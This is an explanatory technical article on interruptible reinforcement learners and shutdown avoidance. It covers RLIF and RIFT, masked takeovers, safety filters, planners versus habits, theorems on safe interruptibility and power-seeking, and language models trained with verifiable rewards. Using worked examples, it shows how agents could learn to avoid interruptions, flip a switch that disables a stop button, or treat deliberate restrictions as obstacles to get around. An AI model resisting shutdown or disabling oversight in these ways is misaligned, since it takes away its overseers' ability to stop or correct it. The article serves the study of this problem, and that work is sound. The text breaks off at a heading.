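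Pronovost and colleagues define the informativeness of the interruptions by the largest difference in true average reward between two policies on this face. The smaller the difference, the more informative the interruptions are about the task. Suppose an operator stops the parcel robot only when it drives fast in the corridor. The robot can avoid interruption by driving slowly, for a return of 8.55, or by never leaving the dock, for a return of 0. The difference is 8.55, up to the factor 1 − γ. If the operator also stops the robot whenever it wastes time, the robot has to choose between the slow corridor route, for a return of 8.55, and the yard, for a return of 8.1. The difference falls to 0.45, so a learner that merely avoids interruption will do fairly well whichever route it chooses.

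The uninterrupted policies must avoid both the actions that the operator stops and earlier actions that make an interruption inevitable. For example, a lander must avoid any action that leaves it falling too fast for thrust to slow it in time, even if the operator doesn't intervene until later.

Pronovost and colleagues also prove that if more than one way of dividing the time remains, no fixed method of choosing among the remaining policies is best for every task. RLIF's underlying algorithm makes the choice by adding a small bonus for random behaviour. As the bonus shrinks towards zero, the learner approaches the most random policy that avoids interruption. This helps to explain the lander's behaviour, because the rule forbids some actions near the ground, and a learner that gains only from randomness has more freedom higher up.

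### Staying close to a prior policy

Their remedy, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, for instance from imitating demonstrations. The learner maximizes

E Σ γᵗ [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ].

The first term penalizes interruptions. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the learner's action probabilities equal those of the prior policy and grows as the two differ more. The weight ω was 0.001 in most of the lander experiments.

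Suppose the prior policy lands gently 60 per cent of the time, hovers 10 per cent of the time and descends too fast 30 per cent of the time, and the operator stops only the fast descents. Under RIFT, the best policy multiplies each prior probability by e^(−φ/ω) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The fast descents almost disappear, while landing and hovering keep their six-to-one ratio and rise to 86 and 14 per cent. Without the prior policy, RLIF would choose landing and hovering half the time each.

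Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT's ideal solution has fewer interruptions than the prior policy, unless the prior policy already has the fewest possible. The proof doesn't cover task performance, which depends on how well the prior policy ranks the remaining options. To check this, they built a prior policy that had learned only from interruptions. That policy landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate.

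In the main experiments, a simulated expert stopped the learner when its action was worse than the expert's by more than a threshold B, measured in the true return. The lander experiments used thresholds of 5, 3 and 1, with lower thresholds making the interruptions more informative. RIFT did better than RLIF on the lander, a running robot and a two-legged walker. Its advantage was largest when the interruptions were uninformative and the prior policy was good. The running robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

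The next table shows how often landings succeeded in tests without interruptions, after training with late or faulty interruptions. The first row comes from the experiment with delays. In a second experiment, with no errors, RLIF succeeded 66 per cent of the time.

| Interruptions in training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
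| Expert misses 80% of the bad steps | 31% | 99% |
| Expert misses 99% of the bad steps | 20% | 95% |
| Needless stops in 60% of good episodes | 56% | 95% |
| Needless stops in 95% of good episodes | 38% | 85% |
| Needless stops in 99% of good episodes | 59% | 61% |

Most of the RLIF figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so small differences between rows mean little. A late stop penalizes an action that may have been harmless. RIFT can tolerate this because the prior policy still provides information about how to land. Needless stops harm learning more than missed ones, because they end the episode and leave the learner with little experience of the final approach. In the last row, the two methods are indistinguishable.

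When the operator's rule forbade even the expert's usual descent, RIFT learned a new way to land. The lander approached the ground more slowly than in any demonstration and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. Engineers hope for this kind of avoidance, and imitation alone would not have produced it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues use stops that end the episode, so in their version of RLIF an expert never shows the learner a better action. Luo and colleagues' robots learned from the expert's actions as well as from the penalty. Both sets of simulated experts relied on numerical estimates of value, and no people took part in the RIFT experiments.

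RIFT records a stop as a cut-off, so the target for the last step is −1 plus the discounted value of the next state. Pronovost and colleagues also tried recording a stop as a true ending, with no penalty. The lander still learned to avoid interruptions, and its success rate collapsed. Without a penalty, the update should have left the prior policy unchanged, so the avoidance came from the end-of-episode signal alone, as in the cart-pole examples.

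### Leaving takeovers out of the policy update

Conrad and colleagues treat a takeover as something a drone should cope with. Their drones fly to a destination among other moving aircraft, with incomplete information about those aircraft's positions. Each drone learns with PPO, and its network has a recurrent memory, a set of internal values that it updates at every step and uses to choose the next action.

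Training lasts 5 million steps. The share of episodes with a takeover rises from zero to one half over the first 2 million steps, so that the drone learns to fly by itself before takeovers become common. Each takeover begins at a random point between steps 20 and 200 and lasts 5 to 20 steps, during which one of four simulated supervisors steers. Three of them try to keep the drone safe, while the fourth steers away from the destination and towards the nearest aircraft. The researchers keep a fifth supervisor, which flies straight ahead, for the tests.

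To leave the overridden steps out of the policy update, Conrad and colleagues set the advantage of the proposed action to zero:

Ãₜ = Âₜ if the policy controls the drone at step t, and Ãₜ = 0 otherwise.

They apply this mask after calculating the advantages, so the takeover still affects the steps before it. Their advantage for a step combines the surprises on all later steps, where a surprise is the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted. Each step of delay multiplies a surprise's weight by 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. If a takeover lasts 20 steps and each is 1 point worse than predicted, the advantage of the last action before the takeover falls by about 11 points, even though the mask removes all 20 overridden steps from the policy update.

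With random takeovers, these 11 points are noise. If supervisors stepped in whenever the drone flew close to another aircraft, the same points would consistently count against flying close. The critic would add to this effect because it still learns from the overridden steps. A separate term in the update, which encourages varied actions, remains active throughout.

During a takeover, the memory keeps updating from observations that result from the supervisor's steering. To help the drone interpret them, Conrad and colleagues add two inputs: the action the policy last proposed and a flag that shows whether somebody replaced it. They compare an ordinary recurrent policy with three versions that feed these inputs into the network in different ways. They pair each interrupted flight with an otherwise identical uninterrupted one, and count a lost success when only the interrupted flight fails.

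| Result after the drone regains control | Ordinary memory | New designs |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions that the uninterrupted twin avoids | 15% | 4–6% |
| Lost successes, scheduled takeovers | 23% | 7–14% |
| Lost successes, takeovers likelier near other aircraft | about 47% | 24–38% |
| Lost successes, human operator | about 65% | 21–25% |

The ordinary policy was trained with the same takeovers and mask, so the improvement comes from the inputs and the memory design. These results do not show whether masking helps. The human results come from one operator and 40 interrupted flights per design.

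In another test, the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted flight, leaving the drone's position unchanged. This raised the collision rate by 4.6 per cent, so takeovers can do harm just by changing the memory. Clearing the memory after each takeover made matters worse, because it also removed information the drone still needed.

The takeovers near other aircraft happened only in the tests, after the drone had stopped learning, so the results don't show whether it would learn to avoid takeovers.

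### Chosen and executed actions in safety filters

Automatic safety filters interrupt robots far more often than human supervisors do, and the filters' designers disagree about what the learner should record. *RECREG* (2026) develops a filter that hands control to a backup policy when the task policy's action looks too risky. It notes that an earlier method, Recovery RL, records the proposed action as if the robot had executed it, which makes the filter part of the environment. The robot can then learn that proposing a risky action leads to whatever the backup policy does. If the backup policy earns less reward, the robot can learn to avoid the filter without a separate penalty. But proposing risky actions has the higher return if the backup policy does better than the untrained robot.

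Whether it is better to record the chosen or the executed action depends partly on how much the two differ. Krasowski and colleagues compared projection, which substitutes the nearest safe action, with replacement, which substitutes another safe action that may be very different. Training on the executed action helped with projection but did harm with replacement. They suggest that after a large change, the policy would hardly ever have chosen the executed action, so it is poor data for improving that policy. They got the best results by recording the chosen action with a penalty for needing the filter, and they recommend this where possible.

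The penalty is milder than RLIF's because the robot still receives its task reward, but as Markgraf and colleagues point out, it changes what the learner optimizes. Suppose a filter limits a steering angle to 10 degrees, which is also the best angle, and random exploration adds or subtracts 2 degrees. A policy that aims for 10 proposes 12 half the time and is penalized, even though the filter corrects the angle to 10. A policy that aims for 8 never exceeds the limit. With a large enough penalty, the robot learns to aim for 8 and steers less than it should.

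Other designs filter the options before the agent chooses, so no override occurs. In *ProSh* (2025), the filter changes the policy's action probabilities, the agent samples an action from the filtered probabilities, and the policy update uses them too. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) precomputes the risk of every action in a small grid and gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step. In one grid with a pursuing adversary, an agent with this list soon reached the goal reliably, while an agent without it kept getting caught.

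If the agent can choose only from a list of permitted actions, the chosen and executed actions are always the same, so it doesn't matter which one is logged. But the list can still affect where the agent goes. If it removes fast driving from the parcel robot's corridor and the learner's target uses only permitted actions, the corridor loses value, just as it would if the robot could not drive fast at all. If the target also includes forbidden actions, it contains Q-values that experience never corrects, because the robot never executes those actions.

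### Better driving or fewer occasions for a takeover

A car can need fewer takeovers without driving any better. Suppose it needs 20 takeovers per 1,000 km in cities and 1 per 1,000 km on motorways. If it drives half its distance on each, it needs 10.5 takeovers per 1,000 km. If it learns to choose routes that are 90 per cent motorway, the rate falls to 2.9. The owner may sometimes want this, but not if the passengers need to get to places in the city. Kendall and colleagues' car drove the same 250 metres every time, so its takeovers could become rarer only if it stayed in its lane for longer.

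Testing a robot with interruptions switched off can also show whether it performs better or only avoids being interrupted. The lander that stays in the air is never interrupted, but it fails this test because it doesn't land. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test for robot arms. When the arm strays more than 2 cm from a demonstrated path, a program takes over and guides it back. The arm receives a reward for completing the task and no penalty for takeovers. After eight minutes of training on inserting a USB plug, it succeeded in all 50 tests without takeovers. An arm that trained for as long without takeovers, starting from 20 demonstrations, succeeded in 20 of 50 tests.

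Takeovers became rarer during this training even though the learner had no direct reason to avoid them. Early on, it had more reason to seek them than to avoid them, because the program's guidance led to rewards that the arm could not yet earn alone. But the corrective movements went into the learner's training data, so it could learn to make them without help. Takeovers also declined partly because, when the arm's starting position was fixed, the program stopped intervening for good after the first successful episode with fewer than ten interventions.

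A learner could also reduce takeovers by disabling the mechanism that allows them. Unlike the warehouse robot, a robot trained with RLIF receives no task reward, so any action that makes takeovers less likely raises its return, however much it delays the work. But Kendall and colleagues' car would lose reward by driving more slowly or stopping to interfere with the controls.

RIFT's prior policy makes such an action less attractive, but only slightly if the action is brief. Suppose the prior policy would flip an off switch once in a million times. Flipping it with certainty has a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, which becomes a penalty of 0.014 when ω is 0.001. Ignoring the delay, the flip is worthwhile if the operator would otherwise interrupt the robot with a probability above 1.4 per cent. A lander that hovers forever, using an action that the prior policy takes 1 per cent of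 the time, receives a penalty of 0.0046 at every step, which adds up to 0.46 with a discount factor of 0.99. The prior policy therefore discourages hovering much more strongly than a single flip of a switch. Pronovost and colleagues' experiments contain no switch that the learner could use to disable the stop.

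## Planners that foresee a shutdown

Yudkowsky objected that an agent which foresees being switched off can resist before anyone presses the button. A learner like a Q-learning agent starts to avoid interruptions only after they have repeatedly lowered its reward, whereas a model-based planner can predict the loss and avoid interruptions before it has lost any reward.

### What a habit needs and what a plan needs

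Suppose the parcel robot's yard is closed, so the robot can either use the corridor as it is or flip the switch on the dock wall first. The operator freezes the robot on 30 per cent of its trips past the connected button, and the log records each freeze as the result of going forward. As before, using the corridor as it is gives a value of 6.3 at this risk, and flipping the switch first gives 8.1.

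A Q-learning robot with a learning rate of 0.1 has to learn both values from experience. Suppose its entries for everything after a flip start at 0. The first delivery after a flip raises only the entry for the last step, from 0 to 1. The entry for entering the corridor starts to rise with the second delivery, and the entry for flipping the switch starts to rise with the third. The entry for flipping passes 6.3 only after 41 deliveries. If the robot tries the switch at random on one trip in twenty, this takes about 820 episodes, during which the operator freezes it more than 200 times.

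A planner that learns its model by counting outcomes needs much less experience. If the operator has frozen it on two of its first eight trips, it estimates the risk at 25 per cent and values the corridor at 6.75. Once it has flipped the switch and found that the button no longer works, it can calculate that flipping first is worth 8.1. If the designer supplies a model that already includes the risk and the switch's effect, the planner flips the switch on its first trip. A planner that wrongly expects a 25 per cent risk will also disable the button, even if nobody would have pressed it.

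An operator can see a habit of avoidance develop, because it forms over hundreds of episodes and the log records both the interruptions and the gradual change in behaviour. A planner may avoid a shutdown with no earlier interruptions or gradual change for the operator to notice.

### Changing the consequence after training

A trained robot that flips the switch could be acting from habit or from a plan, and watching it on ordinary trips doesn't reveal which. Psychologists test for the same difference in animals. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes a typical version. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, for example by pairing them with illness, and let the rats press the lever again.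 No pellets arrive during this test, so the rats can't learn from it that pressing now leads to something unpleasant.

A rat that chooses by predicting the pellet should press less, while a rat that relies on a stored value for pressing should continue, because that value contains no information about which food the lever delivers. Rats with moderate training press less, but rats with extensive training on one lever keep pressing.

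The operator can run the same test on the parcel robot. After the robot has learned to flip the switch, its owner changes the rules so that a freeze counts as a completed delivery and earns 10. The operator places the robot directly in the corridor, with the button connected, and freezes it several times so it can learn the new reward. Then the operator starts the robot from the dock again and watches its first choice.

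A planner now predicts a reward of 10 whether or not the operator freezes it, so it values the corridor at 9 and doesn't flip the switch. The Q-learning robot has raised its Q-value for going forward to 10, but its Q-value for entering the corridor from the dock is still 6.3, so it still flips the switch, although this now lowers its return. It changes its behaviour only after entering the corridor from the dock 11 times with the button connected, which takes about 220 episodes if it does so on one trip in twenty.

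Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) stress in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that this is a difference in kind. However fast it learns, a model-free learner generally has to travel from the test state to the place that changed before it can choose correctly.

The test has to look at a choice made some way before the interruption, because in the corridor both robots have learned about the new reward directly. The change can also go the other way. Suppose a robot has accepted thousands of short pauses that barely reduced its reward. A planner may flip the switch as soon as its model predicts that the next pause will be permanent, while a Q-learning robot will not react until permanent freezes have lowered its estimates.

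An animal can act from a plan at one stage of training and from habit at another. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses either planning or stored values, depending on which gives the less uncertain estimate. Planning makes better use of scarce data, because each new experience can immediately affect every value, but each further step of prediction adds some error. The brain would therefore rely on stored values for well-practised actions that are far from the reward. An artificial agent with both systems could start avoiding a button because of a prediction and go on avoiding it after the prediction had changed.

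### Learners between habit and plan

Some methods pass one version of the test and fail another. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment with people that separates two kinds of change. Participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards swapped, which changes the value of an outcome, or the final pictures swapped, which changes which picture follows which. Afterwards, they choose between the two starting pictures.

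The successor representation stores how often the agent expects to visit each later state, with distant visits discounted. The agent calculates a route's value by multiplying these numbers by the current rewards and adding the results. From the dock, the parcel robot's stored numbers for the corridor route would be 0.63 for a delivery and 0.27 for a freeze. If a delivery earns 10 and a freeze earns nothing, the route is worth 0.63 × 10 = 6.3. Once a freeze also earns 10, the value rises to 6.3 + 2.7 = 9 without any new trips from the dock.

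Suppose the operator instead stops pressing the button, and the robot discovers this in the corridor. The rewards haven't changed, and the stored numbers for the dock still include the old freezes, so the robot keeps flipping the switch. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that people have shown a similar difficulty with changed transitions.

Richard Sutton's Dyna stores values as Q-learning does, but also updates them between real steps, using transitions from a learned model or from memory. Russek and colleagues explain that enough of these extra updates can replace explicit planning. The parcel robot would need only 11 simulated trips from the dock into the corridor, which it could make while standing still.

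The table shows what each robot does if it experiences the change only in the corridor.

| Learner | A freeze now counts as a delivery | The operator no longer presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a one-step model | stops flipping at once | stops flipping at once |
| Successor representation | stops flipping at once | keeps flipping |
| Dyna | stops after about 11 simulated trips | stops after about 11 simulated trips |
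| Q-learning | stops after about 11 real trips | stops after about 11 real trips |

Agents that learn a model don't always behave like the planner in the first row. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, 2022) tested several such agents on a task with two end points, worth 4 and 2 points. After training, they lowered the 4-point reward to 1 and let the agent experience only the area around that end point. An agent that adapts should then head for the other end point from anywhere outside that area.

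In a small grid, three agents that kept tables and learned models did equally well until the reward at one end point was reduced to 1 point, and only one adapted. It predicted one step ahead and used its model to update the values of randomly selected states. The second agent failed because it updated only the state it was in. The third failed because it predicted two steps ahead, so its predictions depended on how it had behaved during training. Both mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Sarsa(λ), which has no model, did better than these two because it kept going to the devalued end point and collecting the 1 point.

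Two agents with neural networks, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly when they controlled a simulated arm from camera images. *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which introduced the test, had applied it to MuZero, another model-based agent, and Wan and colleagues report that it showed a similar weakness. PlaNet's result is the most surprising, because PlaNet makes a new plan before each action. Two newer versions of Dreamer have since appeared, and these tests changed a reward and involved no shutdown. But they show that a learned model is not enough to make an agent adjust at once.

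### What a learned model records

A planner can foresee only the interruptions that its model includes. When the log records overrides as executed actions, a one-step model learned from it leaves out the operator. The parcel robot then plans as if it will always carry out the actions it chooses, so it values the corridor at 9 and has no reason to flip the switch.

Logging executed actions protects a planner less reliably if its model predicts several steps at once. Suppose the model predicts where the robot will be two steps after it leaves the dock for the corridor. If the operator sends the robot back on 30 per cent of trips, the model assigns a 70 per cent probability to the office and 30 per cent to the dock, whichever action the log records in between. The value of the corridor then falls from 9 to about 8.3.

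Endings can enter a model explicitly. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. One of its networks, the world model, learns from logged observations, actions and rewards. It also learns to predict a continuation flag c, which is 1 while the episode goes on and 0 when it ends. Two other networks then learn from sequences that the world model imagines: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. The target return for each imagined step is

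Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁],

where v is the critic's estimate and λ sets how much weight the rest of the imagined sequence gets.

If the world model predicts an ending, c is 0 and the return is just the immediate reward r. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, so an agent that earns 1 point per step and is predicted to continue forever has a return of about 333. A predicted ending reduces this to 1. If the log records a stop-button press as the end of the episode, the actor can learn from imagined stops to avoid the button, and a few real stops may be enough to train the predictor. If the software treats the stop as a cut-off and leaves the continuation flag at 1, the predictor does not learn to predict stops.

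Recording executed actions would not completely remove the effect of overrides on DreamerV3. The actor's choices always take effect in imagined sequences, but the critic also trains on real sequences from the log, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones. Its targets for the real sequences include the logged rewards, so they reflect any drop in reward caused by forced actions. The critic's estimates could pass some of that effect on to the actor.

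Dreamer learns from predictions, but Hafner and colleagues state that its actor selects actions "without lookahead planning". Murphy calls this background planning and contrasts it with PlaNet's planning at decision time. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes Dreamer as a form of Dyna. A trained Dreamer agent that avoids a button is therefore following a habit it learned largely from imagined experience. If the button's effect changed, the agent would have to update its world model and then retrain its actor before it behaved differently.

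### Orseau and Armstrong's universal agent

Orseau and Armstrong also address the concern that a highly intelligent agent would resist being shut down because shutdown would lower its expected reward. Their counterexample is an ideal planner that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment and can still be safely interruptible.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" rejects the obvious candidate, the uncomputable agent AIXI, because its behaviour is optimal only relative to the probabilities it starts with. If these are badly chosen, AIXI may never try the actions that would correct them, and its behaviour need not converge to the best possible even on average. Safe interruptibility requires this convergence, so AIXI could fail the definition even if nobody ever interrupted it. The rejection therefore doesn't show that AIXI would resist interruption.

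They instead chose an agent by Lattimore and Hutter, with small changes. It has a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments. At each stage, it picks the first environment that fits everything it has observed and follows the best policy for that environment. It also sometimes explores by taking random actions for log t steps in a row, where t is the number of steps so far.

By Theorem 18, this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense, in which its average shortfall approaches zero, if it obeys an interruption with probability θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). The proof first shows that the agent changes its model only finitely many times, because no observation can rule out the true environment. The last model might still be wrong about places the agent no longer visits. If these errors kept lowering the agent's return by some fixed amount, a short sequence of the right actions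 would produce an observation that the model had not predicted. Random exploration would eventually hit on such a sequence during a stretch without interruptions, and the agent would discard the model, which therefore could not have been its last.

This works only if the agent explores more than in Lattimore and Hutter's version. At their exploration rate, θ could rise only as fast as 1 − 1/log(log t), and after a million steps the agent would still ignore 38 per cent of presses instead of 7 per cent.

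The guarantee is still far from practical. Suppose only one sequence of ten actions would reveal the error, the agent chooses among four actions at each step, and the operator presses the button every time. Around the millionth step, the probability that the agent begins to explore, ignores the button ten times in a row and happens to take the right actions is about 2 in 10²¹.

A more important limitation is that the agent is indifferent to overrides because it never predicts them. Its models predict observations from actions, and its history records a forced action as if the agent had chosen it. When it plans, it assumes that it will carry out the plan. The parcel robot is indifferent in the same way when its log records executed actions.

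A planner that does predict its own overrides behaves differently. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state problem, a planner that knows θ would calculate that when overrides are frequent, it earns the most reward by staying out of the second state.

Like the theorem for Q-learning, Theorem 18 covers only overrides. Suppose that, instead of overriding the robot's actions, an operator carries it off whenever it enters the corridor with the button connected, and that flipping the switch prevents this. The best policy is then to flip the switch. The theorem guarantees that the agent will approach the best policy on average, so the agent will learn to avoid being interrupted.

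### Shutdowns that never occurred in training

In the earlier cases, learners avoided interruptions that had occurred in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation even if its training included no shutdowns.

One analysis assumes that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward for each state, which may differ from the reward the designer used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin at the end of the level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit the training data. When experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

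Suppose the agent reaches a state it never saw in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to new states, some of which it can visit repeatedly. All rewards are zero or positive, and the discount factor is high enough that repeated visits count for more than a single visit.

If a goal leads the agent to shut down, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than every state the agent could revisit, because otherwise it would do better to carry on. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one revisitable state gives a goal under which the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly by staying on. This new goal also fits the training data, since the agent visited neither state in training. With n revisitable states, each goal that leads the agent to shut down has n counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training therefore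 lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

For example, a robot in a new building might be able to shut down or settle in one of three rooms. If one of the four outcomes has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the robot shuts down in one case out of four. With most other rewards, it shuts down less often. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, settling in a room is worth ten times the room's reward, and the robot shuts down in only one case in 4,000.

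The argument extends *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which shows that a decision procedure tends to keep its options open if small changes to its goal can redirect it towards those options. The rewards must not be negative, because changing their sign can make ending the episode attractive, as in cart-pole.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent chooses the best actions for its goal in places it has never visited. A Q-learning table has only its initial values for those places, so the argument applies to agents that can predict where unfamiliar actions lead.

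### Whether all compatible goals are equally likely

Krakovna and Kramar convert a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. They list this among the simplifying assumptions they would like later work to relax. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* mainly criticizes this assumption.

Thorstad imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake and could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that a decent person walks away, because they have learned about theft and cruelty in other situations. He argues that current AI systems also learn to recognize general features of situations, so a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that encountered requests similar to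 a shutdown request in training may have learned to comply with them.

The n/(n + 1) result holds if swapping the rewards of two unvisited states never changes a goal's probability, which is a weaker condition than all goals being equally likely. If training instead makes each goal that favours shutdown k times as likely as each of its swapped counterparts, the minimum probability of avoiding shutdown becomes n/(n + k). With nine revisitable states, this minimum is 90 per cent for k = 1, 50 per cent for k = 9 and 8 per cent for k = 100. The theorem does not determine k, which depends on how training shapes what the agent generalizes.

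If the agent's goal depends on features rather than on individual states, the number of states may not affect whether it avoids shutdown. Suppose a robot values each delivery at w₁ and following an instruction at w₂. In a new building, it can make a delivery every five steps, and with a discount factor of 0.9 these deliveries are worth 1.6w₁ in total. The robot complies with an instruction to shut down if w₂ is greater than 1.6w₁, whether the building has three rooms or 300. By the earlier count, a robot in a building with 300 rooms would avoid shutdown under at least 99.7 per cent of the compatible goals.

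Training can narrow down these weights. If the robot gave up an immediate delivery in training to follow an instruction, w₂ must be at least as large as w₁. Goals with w₂ between w₁ and 1.6w₁ would fit the data but still lead the robot to refuse. Training it to give up more deliveries for an instruction would rule out those goals.

CoinRun is evidence against equal chances, because if training had picked rewards for the unvisited states at random, the agent would have had no particular reason to head for the end of the level when the coin was somewhere else. It had learned a general goal, as Thorstad would expect, but the wrong one. An agent could similarly learn from its training that carrying on is good, and apply this to a shutdown it has never encountered. Without equal chances, there is no general reason to expect either avoidance in most cases or compliance. Thorstad accepts the related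 concern that training may include too little experience with shutdown requests, and considers proposals to add more reasonable.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) questions how much such results can predict. It accepts that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but argues that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. When they can't, the claim can't be used to predict what the agent will do. Shutdown should be one of the easier cases to rank, since an agent that has shut down can't do anything further.

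### What a shutdown request tells a planner

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, in which case somebody presses it with probability g, or it can lower this probability to f. It can also raise the probability by pressing the button itself. If the agent values carrying on at U and being shut down at P, interfering with the button gains it

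(g − f)(U − P).

The agent has the same incentive as the warehouse robot, but with no penalty for the avoiding action. Thornley proves, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, that the agent will prevent the button press whenever it prefers the outcome it expects without the press.

Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what the agent expects. Suppose a delivery robot values a delivery at 9 and injuring somebody at −100. If it estimates the risk of an injury at 1 per cent, carrying on is worth about 8. A shutdown request from the operator might raise this estimate to 20 per cent. Carrying on would then be worth about −11, so the robot would prefer to be shut down. This works only if the robot's goal penalizes injuries and its model treats the operator's request as evidence of danger. If its only reward is for deliveries, it will still value carrying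 on at 9 after the request.

An agent might also object to ignoring a request, whatever happens afterwards. Thornley's assumptions exclude this, because they require the agent to be indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button. In the formula, such an aversion would add a penalty c for tampering, and the agent would leave the button alone if c were greater than (g − f)(U − P). Thornley argues that training this aversion into an agent by hand would be difficult. Thorstad answers that designers would need to do so only if the agent otherwise cared little about what people want, and he thinks Thornley has yet to show that it would care so little.

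## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model can read a notice that it is about to be shut down and write a plan before it responds. Like a planner, it could therefore avoid a shutdown the first time it faces one. Some models have done this in tests since 2025, and researchers disagree about the cause.

### Rewards for answers that a program can check

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and many add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, describe the basic method. The model writes an answer y to a problem, and a program compares it with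 a criterion y*. In maths, the program might check whether two formulas are equivalent, and in coding it might run the answer against a set of tests. Training maximizes the average score,

E[ f(y, y*) ],

where f is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The state is the text so far, each token is an action, and the only reward comes at the end.

Developers usually train these models with policy-gradient methods. One of these methods, REINFORCE leave-one-out, has the model write several answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If two of four answers are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and an incorrect one has 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. The update makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the incorrect ones less likely.

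This kind of training contains many interruptions. A rule normally cuts off any answer that exceeds a token limit. If the model can use tools, such as a program that runs its code, another rule stops commands that take too long. Tool calls can also fail because a rule blocks them, a server is down, or the model gave the wrong file name. Of these failures, only the blocked calls are interruptions in the strict sense, but they may look the same to the learner as ordinary faults. Announced shutdowns are probably rare, since they would teach the model nothing about maths or code.

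### What the rewards teach about being cut off

An answer that is cut off before its conclusion scores 0 because there is no result to check. In the formula from the warehouse example, H is therefore 0, and G is the chance that a finished answer is correct. Suppose a model's finished answers are correct 90 per cent of the time when it reasons at length and 70 per cent when it reasons briefly. If the token limit cuts off 40 per cent of the long answers and 5 per cent of the short ones, long answers earn 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on average and short ones earn 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the model learns to reason briefly. If a higher limit cuts off only 10 per cent of the long answers, they earn 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average, and the model learns to reason at length.

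Writing briefly is a harmless form of interruption avoidance, like the parcel robot's detour through the yard. But if the model could change the limit setting, the same rewards would favour doing so.

Leaving the cut-off answers out of the update would favour long answers, through the same bias as deleting interrupted runs. Pardo and colleagues' remedy of estimating what would have followed a cut-off needs a value estimate, which leave-one-out training doesn't have. The guarantee for Q-learning doesn't help either, because safe interruptibility does not work with policy-gradient methods, as Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

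This training may teach a model to persist, though it teaches nothing specific about shutdown notices. Suppose a failed command blocks the model's progress on a task. If the model stops and reports the problem, the checker gives it 0. If it looks for another way and succeeds half the time, its average reward is 0.5. Training therefore makes the model more likely to look for another way, whether the obstacle is a fault or a deliberate restriction.

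A developer could add tasks with deliberate obstacles, where stopping earns 1 and carrying on earns 0. If a share s of all obstacles are deliberate and the model can't distinguish them from faults, stopping earns s on average and carrying on earns 0.5(1 − s), so carrying on is better until s reaches one third. If the model can recognize deliberate obstacles, it can learn to stop at them without giving up at every fault, and a much smaller share may be enough.

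A model could learn to prevent interruptions because they reduced its reward during training. It could also learn to persist at tasks and treat a shutdown as another obstacle, or it could imitate human text, which includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. The table shows what each explanation alone predicts about resistance to shutdown.

| Source of the behaviour | Before reinforcement learning | When the task is already finished | After training without interruptions |
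|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from interruptions | absent | absent | absent |
| Generalized from persistence at tasks | weak | absent | present |
| Imitated from human text | present | present | present |

These predictions are rough. For example, a model could learn some persistence from text alone, because people also write about finishing what they have started.

### Tests with an announced shutdown

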